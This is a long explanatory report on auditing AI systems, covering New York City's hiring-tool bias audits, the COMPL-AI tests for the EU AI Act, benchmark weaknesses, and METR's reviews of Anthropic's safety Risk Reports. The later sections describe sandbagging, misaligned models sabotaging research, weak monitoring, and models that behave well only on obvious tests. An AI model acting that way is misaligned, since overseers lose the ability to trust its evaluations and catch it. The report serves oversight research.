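But the law sets no passing value. A hospital that publishes a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.10, has complied and may keep using the tool. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the employer only has to publish the figure. A hospital with a ratio of 0.98 would break the law if it didn't post its summary.

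Many people nevertheless treat 0.8 as a pass mark. It comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to decide which hiring practices to examine more closely. Other discrimination laws still apply in New York, so a rejected applicant could use the published 0.70 as evidence in a lawsuit. Its weight as evidence is less certain than before because a 2025 executive order put the federal doctrine of liability for unintended discriminatory effects under scrutiny.

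### How the ratio can change while the tool stays the same

The arithmetic is exact, but somebody has to choose the data. DCWP lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers using the same tool, as long as the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the hospital's 200 applicants are pooled with 800 from other employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
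|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Other employers | 220 of 400 | 220 of 400 | 1.00 |
| All together | 280 of 500 | 262 of 500 | 0.94 |

The hospital may publish the pooled ratio of 0.94, even though its own applicants were selected at a different ratio. Pooling can also show a gap between men and women when no employer has one. Suppose one employer selects 80% of its applicants and another selects 20%, each with equal rates for men and women. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first employer and 80 of 100 women apply to the second, with the rest applying to the other employer, the pooled selection rates are 68% for men and 32% for women, a ratio of 0.47.

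Real data show the masking effect. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened with online games for 156 employers. Across all applications, the vendor's software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also calculated the ratio separately for each position. Among the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio for Black applicants below 0.8 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

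The applications show what a pooled audit can miss, but they do not measure compliance with New York's law because they came from around the world between 2018 and 2022, before the city enforced it. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate ratios for each position, and note that the city's guidance includes an example that merges several employers' data.

Missing answers can change the ratio too. Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves those who don't out of the calculation, reporting only their number. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 600 of them don't state their sex. Among the other 400, the tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, which gives a ratio of 0.90. If the 600 were half men and half women, and the tool selected 180 of those men and 120 of those women, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants would be 0.75. A reader of the summary would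 see that 600 people were left out but could not tell whether including them would raise or lower the ratio.

In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits under the law that they could find up to November 2024. They showed that counting the applicants with missing data could often push a tool's impact ratio below 0.8. This does not establish bias, because those applicants might equally resemble the others.

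For tools that give scores, the auditor uses a different rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio is then 1.00. If the hospital interviews only the top 40, and 30 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's, but the published ratio is still 1.00. Before the city adopted the measure, researchers at the audit firm Holistic AI criticised it in *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) because it does not account for how scores are spread above and below the median.

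When a group is small, one person's score can change the ratio sharply. In the "culture fit" example, one category consists of four women, two of whom scored above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If one more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00. An auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four women made up 2.4% of the sample.

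Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rule also does not specify whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole decision, including what recruiters do with the tool's result. The impact ratio covers only the categories in the law. If the suitable nurses had been the hospital's only applicants, the CV-screening tool's impact ratio for women would have been 0.89, which is above four-fifths. The tool turned down half of the nurses with a long career break, but an auditor following the rule would not have compared that group with any other.

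### How an employer gets out of the law

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under DCWP's narrow reading, an employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

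The hospital is clearly covered if it interviews everyone who scores above 60 and nobody else. It could instead weight the score at 40%, a recruiter's opinion at 40% and experience at 20%. The score would then no longer outweigh every other criterion, so the hospital could stop commissioning audits, provided it never used the score to overrule the recruiter. If the recruiter rated nearly everyone "good", the score would still decide most cases.

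Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, blame industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested how much of this information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

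The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Students who found nothing had often clicked through almost 20 pages.

The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also added employers from an earlier search for audits to the list they sampled from, which may have raised the count. However, the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

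The figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 used a covered tool. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered and does not have to announce the decision. If only 14 used a covered tool, all of them had posted their audits, but if 200 did, only 7% had.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor or withholding a completed audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is lawful and may have been what some supporters of the law wanted.

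Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted, only nine were below 0.8. Perhaps most of the tools were fair by this measure, but employers also had good reason to withhold bad results. The fine for a single violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 might therefore prefer to withhold the audit and risk the fine, or to change how it weighs the score and declare itself exempt. The published ratios would look much the same whether most tools were fair or employers withheld the bad results, so they are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

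More audits appeared later, but Gerchick and colleagues found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, although much of it may fall outside the law. Some employers or auditors had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

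### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. The auditors said they had great difficulty getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and is not legally required to hand them over.

They also disagreed about who should count as an auditor and what the job involves. The researchers identified four roles that auditors played, each with different services. In nine of the interviews, auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because clients cared about it. The rule therefore serves as an informal pass mark, but an employer that misses it has no duty to repair the tool or stop using it.

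Not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, and 17 interviews are too few to show how common each problem was. Auditors may also exaggerate how unhelpful their clients are. But their complaint about data is consistent with Gerchick and colleagues' finding that published audits often left unclear whose applicants the auditor had pooled.

### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit concluding that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

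The most useful part is a direct comparison. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both work for a firm that sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement.)

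Two public bodies reached very different verdicts from much the same evidence, even though the law contains an exact formula. Vague rules on data and independence may explain some of the difference. But DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so careless reviewing probably explains much of it. The 17 are only potential violations, and nobody has published a full investigation of them. The comparison also leaves out employers that posted nothing, among whom violations may be more common.

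DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's line for enquiries and complaints, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call got through, the line would help only applicants who suspected that software had turned them down, and an employer that skips the audit may well also fail to notify applicants that it uses such software.

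Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it. The city reviewed those 32 companies without waiting for complaints about each one, so it evidently had some freedom to act on its own initiative.

### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP answered that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. Most test calls had been misrouted, so the lack of evidence did little to show that employers were complying. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It would not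 study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations in the Comptroller's report, though it might look into some of them.

The department has since gained a tougher commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plan for AI emphasized enforcing existing laws. However, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public.

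Judging by an August summary, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the duties have not changed. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement could therefore make many more audits public without obliging anyone to act on them. Two auditors can repeat New York's test exactly, but few employers are known to have taken it, and the law attaches no consequence to the result.

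Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. Unlike New York City, Illinois does not require an audit, so the two sides in a dispute may have to argue about which figures prove discrimination.

A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows parts of New York's approach but leaves out the audit. Employers will have to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses. Courts may consider an employer's bias tests when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to run them, but employers will not have to publish bad results.

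## COMPL-AI: turning legal requirements into automated tests

In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released a set of automated tests drawn from the whole EU AI Act, a more ambitious project than New York City's single formula for one kind of software. The tests are for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Anyone can download the tests and run them without an auditor. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) calls the project the first technical interpretation of the Act.

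### From a legal principle to a score

The Act's preamble sets out ethical principles for AI, such as transparency and fairness. Guldimann and colleagues took six of them, collected the duties the Act attaches to each, and restated those duties as 18 technical requirements. They then looked for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark gives a result from 0 to 1. They averaged the results to score each requirement, then each principle, and then the model.

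The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine passes through every step:

| Step | AI disclosure |
|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency, which includes making people aware that they are interacting with AI |
| Legal duty | Article 50(1): providers must design systems so that the people using them are informed of this |
| Technical requirement | The model discloses that it is an AI |
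| Benchmark | 74 invented scenarios with yes/no questions, some of them misleading, in which the model must deny being human |
| Score | The share of scenarios in which it does so |

Llama 2-13B Chat, an open model from Meta, got all 74 disclosure questions right. Yi-34B Chat scored 0.36 on them, or about 27 of the 74, but ranked slightly higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.74. Disclosure is one of four scored requirements under transparency, which is one of five scored principles, so failing every disclosure question lowers a model's overall score by only 0.05. When the researchers averaged over requirements instead of principles, Llama ranked higher, by 0.69 to 0.68.

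COMPL-AI's developers chose simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. But the Act also does not let a provider make up for breaking one requirement by doing well on another. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) therefore adds knock-out criteria, which a model must meet whatever its average. In the paper's pilot of two models and 20 security scenarios, one model scored 7.13 out of 10 but was disqualified because a planted instruction had manipulated its output. The other had an unresolved knock-out under Brazilian data protection law, so a strict Brazilian buyer would have rejected both. The researchers also set the weights themselves.

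### Twelve models and many blanks

Guldimann and colleagues tested nine open models and three closed ones. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 for Llama 2-7B Chat and Mistral-7B Instruct to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. All 12 did well at avoiding toxic text (0.96 or more) and poorly on fairness (0.63 or less). These models are now several generations old, so their scores are of less lasting interest than the gaps in the tests.

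Six of the 18 requirements had no benchmark. Explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) had no agreed measure. The other four call for paperwork, including a general description of the model and a form about the energy used to train it.

Three of the remaining 12 did not distinguish between the models. The researchers could not test training data because they had no access to it. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none put a hidden watermark in its text. The privacy test could not detect memorised personal data in any model, so they all scored a perfect 1, which still counted towards the averages.

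COMPL-AI also has no pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues say they cannot turn a score into a verdict on compliance until official standards exist, and that their software is not an official auditing tool. Unlike following EN 18286, following COMPL-AI creates no presumption of conformity. They concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied, but mainly because developers had published too little about training, which can be checked without a benchmark.

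### Newer versions and results

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the suite. According to their project page, *COMPL-AI*, they are replacing benchmarks that had become too easy or had leaked into training data, and plan to cover the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. They warn against comparing old and new scores, even on the same benchmark, because the scoring method has changed. The page currently lists 27 tests under nine requirements, which do not include privacy, copyright, training data or watermarks. Nine of the tests measure capability. INSAIT has also reported "significant compliance gaps" in smaller models distilled from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models.

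The French bank BNP Paribas has built a dashboard, based on COMPL-AI's requirements, for staff who approve AI systems but do not write code. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models against five of the requirements and combined four of the five results for each model into a "Trust Factor" out of 100. The models scored between 58.9 and 67.0, all in the orange band.

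About 35 points of every total came from two weighted scores that had nothing to do with the models. Robustness was 1.000 for all four because a simpler check had replaced the real one. Privacy was 0.728 for all four because the software scanned a set of invented bank documents instead of the model. The green band starts at 70, which Quériaux and colleagues call a policy choice with no basis in the Act. If the bank had set the limit at 65, three of the four models would have been green.

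They also recount a meeting at which a reviewer asked what one model's disclosure score of 0.50 was based on. Someone had to search a 209-line log to find that it came from ten responses. With so few responses, a score of 0.50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

### Whether the test measures what the law means

Researchers call this question construct validity, meaning how far a test score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. For a compliance test, that is whatever the law requires.

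Article 50 applies to the system that people use, but COMPL-AI tests only the model. The CV-screening company's agent could sign its emails to applicants "Anna" even though the model behind it denies being human in all 74 scenarios and scores 1.00. Most applicants never ask, and if the agent doesn't volunteer that it is an AI, the company has not informed them. Conversely, a provider could put Yi-34B Chat, which scores 0.36, on a web page headed "You are chatting with an AI" and probably comply.

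The interpretability test is further from the legal text. Article 13 requires that organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output. COMPL-AI measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98. That is useful, but it would not help a hospital understand why the tool gave a nurse 40 out of 100. One of the two fairness benchmarks measures how much a model's guess about someone's income depends on their sex. A model could score perfectly on it and still mark down nurses who had taken a career break.

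The problem is common among benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. When developers defined what they were measuring, almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

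*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial remedy from social science, which is to check that different tests of the same property agree with one another (convergent validity) and can be distinguished from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). If fairness scores rose with mathematics scores, for example, the fairness test would probably be measuring general ability. COMPL-AI allows few such comparisons because it has one test of disclosure and two of fairness.

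A test suite can also miss a subject altogether. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the risks named in the Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The finding covers only six popular public benchmarks, and developers run other tests for these dangers.

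### Tests that wear out

Even a valid test can stop working once developers have seen it. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a benchmark's questions from its training data and gets 60% of the rest right. It will score 76%, which overstates its ability. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks in training GPT-4. COMPL-AI is open source, so a developer could likewise train a model on the disclosure questions without doing anything about "Anna".

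A model may also behave well only when the test is obvious. Prandi and colleagues warn that training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in plain test scenarios without removing tendencies that cleverer prompts bring out. Asking a model bluntly whether it is human is a plain test, and the same model might answer differently after 30 friendly messages and an instruction from the company to stay in character.

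Scores can go out of date, because a new model, or new instructions to the old one, can change the answers. An automated test is cheap to rerun, which is an advantage over a yearly audit, but someone still has to rerun it on the version that customers use.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) present BenchRisk, a system for scoring such weaknesses. They adapted NIST's method for assessing information-security risks and reviewed the public documentation of 26 benchmarks. They found 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, and 196 possible countermeasures.

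Each failure starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity the researchers estimate. Countermeasures lower one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the reduction. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues then convert the points to a scale from 0 to 100 for each of five qualities, including longevity, which is how well a benchmark will hold up over time.

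All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one quality, and most did very badly on longevity. Four of the weak ones are still on COMPL-AI's list. AILuminate, a safety benchmark designed to inform business decisions, did best:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Longevity | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Prejudiced answers to ambiguous questions | 0 | 49 |
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 0 | 38 |
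| BOLD | Bias in continuing sentences from Wikipedia | 8 | 26 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic continuations of ambiguous text | 0 | 25 |
| AILuminate | Unsafe responses | 75 | 74 |

A low BenchRisk score means that the researchers found few safeguards, but it does not prove that the benchmark has given wrong answers. The estimates are also subjective, and five of the researchers agreed only moderately when they scored BBQ separately. Some people who worked on BenchRisk also helped create AILuminate and BBQ. In future, benchmark developers will score their own benchmarks without having to supply evidence, so buyers will have to trust those scores.

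BenchRisk also shows a conflict between keeping a test reliable over time and making it auditable. Academics publish their questions so that others can repeat the test, and two auditors need the same questions to reach the same verdict, but developers can train on published questions. AILuminate scores well on longevity partly because its owners keep the evaluator secret. An auditor could similarly keep its questions secret and change them regularly, but the developer would then have to trust that the test was fair.

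### Checking the organisation while the system runs

Other software checks whether an organisation follows its own rules, rather than how good its model is. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing those rules in a machine-readable file attached to an AI agent. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or refers it to a human, and the file sets out what the system must record. The CV-screening company could forbid its agent from emailing a rejection until a recruiter had approved it. Software could enforce this rule on every email, and an auditor could see when anyone had changed the rule.

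Mavračić's evidence is a set of example cards for a bank's payment agent, a medical triage assistant and military mission planning. The cards pass a validator that comes with the proposal. They show that one format can express rules from very different fields, but they don't include results from a working bank or hospital.

The validator mostly checks form. It requires at least one reference each to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, but it cannot check whether those references are apt. Judging by the checks Mavračić lists, it doesn't look for gaps in the rules either. In the banking rules printed in the paper, the agent may pay up to 2,000 to a known payee if the risk is low. No printed rule allows or forbids a low-risk payment of 3,000 to the same payee, or sends it to a human. The complete card may have a rule for this case, but a card without one could still pass the validator.

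Traccia, the software that Naik and colleagues are promoting, logs each step of an AI application as it happens, including the model's version, safety checks and any human review. It then packages the records by article of the Act, so a reviewer's decision, for instance, counts towards human oversight under Article 14. Each package carries a hash, a short code computed from its contents that no longer matches if somebody alters them.

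Naik and colleagues demonstrate Traccia on a single made-up loan-approval assistant. The software blocks attempts to manipulate the assistant before they reach the model, removes email addresses and records who reviewed a decision. It also flags parts of an application that have no safety check, which a company that only wants to look compliant might prefer not to know. Naik and colleagues say that developers need no special compliance code, although their example includes lines that declare the system high-risk and switch on the checks. They accept that Traccia does not replace a company's compliance processes, and give no figures on whether it catches more faults than an ordinary audit.

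### Does automation end box-ticking?

The best argument for continuous checks is that they eliminate sampling. An auditor who samples the loan company's releases may miss the untested ones, but software that compares every release with the test records would find them the same day. It is also harder to fake compliance all year than to tidy the paperwork before an audit. This argument seems right when the question is factual and the software reads the original records.

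Automated evidence is weaker where the company decides what to record. A hash can show that nobody has altered a record since the software made it, but not that the record is true. The loan company could run 500 invented applications through its assistant and export an unaltered log of them. A reviewer who approves each refusal within two seconds leaves the same entry under Article 14 as one who reads the file, unless someone checks the times. Delve, the compliance platform, allegedly marked background checks as complete when nobody had done them. If so, continuous monitoring of that field would have shown the checks as complete all year.

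Language models make the written part of the evidence easier to produce. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) compared AI assistants that answer questions about the Act. The best scored around 90% and the worst about 30 percentage points less, but even the weaker ones generally sounded highly professional, so a busy auditor could easily mistake a weak assistant's answers for a strong one's. Auditors can use models too. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten models graded 120 excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with the Act. Grades from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were within one point of the human experts' median on all but seven excerpts, though some other models were more lenient than the experts. But neither a person nor a model can tell from the documentation alone whether the system matches it.

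Automation also draws attention to the requirements it can score. COMPL-AI could score AI disclosure but not explainability, and a manager with a dashboard will probably spend money on improving a low score before addressing a missing one. In BNP Paribas's small trial, ten people, nearly all AI researchers, answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with the dashboard and 27 with the raw files. Yet only three of the ten correctly counted the tests behind the scores when using the dashboard, compared with seven when using the raw files. That difference could be chance, but a reader who cannot see how little was tested is likely to trust the score too much.

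A regulator can easily check the disclosure duty, which has applied since August 2026, without using the benchmark or the log. An official could apply for a job through the CV-screening company's system, exchange a few emails with "Anna", and look for any statement in them that Anna is a machine.

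## Outside review of AI developers' own safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models judge them against their own policies, known as safety frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework sets out how the developer will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control.

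The main promise is usually conditional. The developer names a dangerous ability, explains how it will test models for that ability, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. Some developers also promise to hold a model back until the safeguards are ready.

### Following the procedure and being right

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model on 50 laboratory problems before release, and to add safeguards if the model solves 20 or more. A new model solves 12, the head of safety signs the result, and the company releases the model. An auditor checking procedure would compare the dates, read the test log, find the signature and record no fault, and a second auditor would almost certainly agree.

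Then another team gives the same model better instructions and more time, and it solves 26. Or perhaps the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, the developer kept its promise but reached the wrong conclusion. To discover this, a reviewer has to question the test itself. This kind of substantive review is harder to audit against a fixed standard, because two experts can disagree about how hard to push the model or whether the 50 problems resemble the work of making a weapon.

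### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They rated each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

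Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

On external audit, G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Anthropic, which promised only procedural reviews, scored 75%, OpenAI scored 50% and several others scored 10%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

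These scores rate what companies have promised in writing. G42's 90% does not show that an auditor ever visited the company, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match practice. Their criteria also build on a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others earlier in the year. Reviewers who gave less weight to governance and more to testing might have ranked the companies differently.

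The wording Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks matters more for auditors than the companies' ranking. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final say. An auditor can find that a company broke a promise to consider something only if there is no sign that anyone considered it. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

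### What has changed since

Anthropic's changes are the best documented, and they include both strengthening and weakening. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the criticism of Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

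A procedural audit checks only whether a company keeps its current commitments, so an auditor can no longer fail Anthropic for breaking the one it has withdrawn. Amodei may still be right that a rigid promise about an unfamiliar technology will become unsuitable over time.

Anthropic has let outsiders review more than its procedures. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues at length for a rating of the danger its models pose, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of them. These reviews began with a pilot, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let staff give interviews.

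Other companies have at least made a general promise of outside review. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence" pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. "Partner" could mean anything from giving evaluators a place to work on site to answering a questionnaire, so it is largely unclear from the pledge what evaluators will see.

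### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging the research it is supposed to help with.

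In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case for "low" rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anybody noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations should do little harm.
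5. If known or situation-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
6. Safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one caused by hidden misalignment of the pervasive kind.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

The strength of the third claim depends on whether the lines of evidence for it are independent. Anthropic offers four. It says that two make hidden misalignment "unlikely", two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at even, two lines of evidence each cut them by a factor of five, and the other two each cut them by a factor of two. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. If all four depend on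 the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would behave badly in tests, together they may justify only one cut by a factor of five, which leaves a probability of about 17%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the section, which contained examples missing from the public version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

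Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends mostly on the first of the eight claims and little on the third, fifth or sixth. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods would find low risk either way, that finding is weak evidence that the risk is low.

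The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to know.

It may seem odd that the reviewers could learn this and still accept the rating. Some invented figures show how both can be reasonable. Suppose a misaligned model attempts ten acts of serious sabotage in a year:

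| | Attempts that would work if nobody intervened | Attempts that monitoring misses | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model, good monitoring | 1% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Limited model, poor monitoring | 1% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Capable model, good monitoring | 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Capable model, poor monitoring | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |

If monitoring turns out to be poor, the risk from a limited model rises fivefold but stays small. A more capable model under the same poor monitoring is 50 times as dangerous. A "low" rating that rests on limited capabilities therefore soon becomes outdated as models improve. Anthropic says its own argument is limited partly because models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and because capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

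### Anthropic's response

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it did neither. They made small changes after hearing its comments but did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a reply to the criticisms. Five days before the review came out, it had announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. This answers a complaint about access, but not the complaint that the argument was inadequate, which Jurkovic and colleagues made after reading Anthropic's internal text.

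Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the new terms also ended the company's veto over METR's publications. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

It soon used that right. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence that it could not discuss. Unlike the October reviewers, who saw little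 but could publish all of it, the November team saw a great deal and had to ask readers to trust its judgement on the most important points.

### Agreeing with the conclusion and not the argument

The October verdict fits a pattern. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the survey alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model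 had automated an important field.

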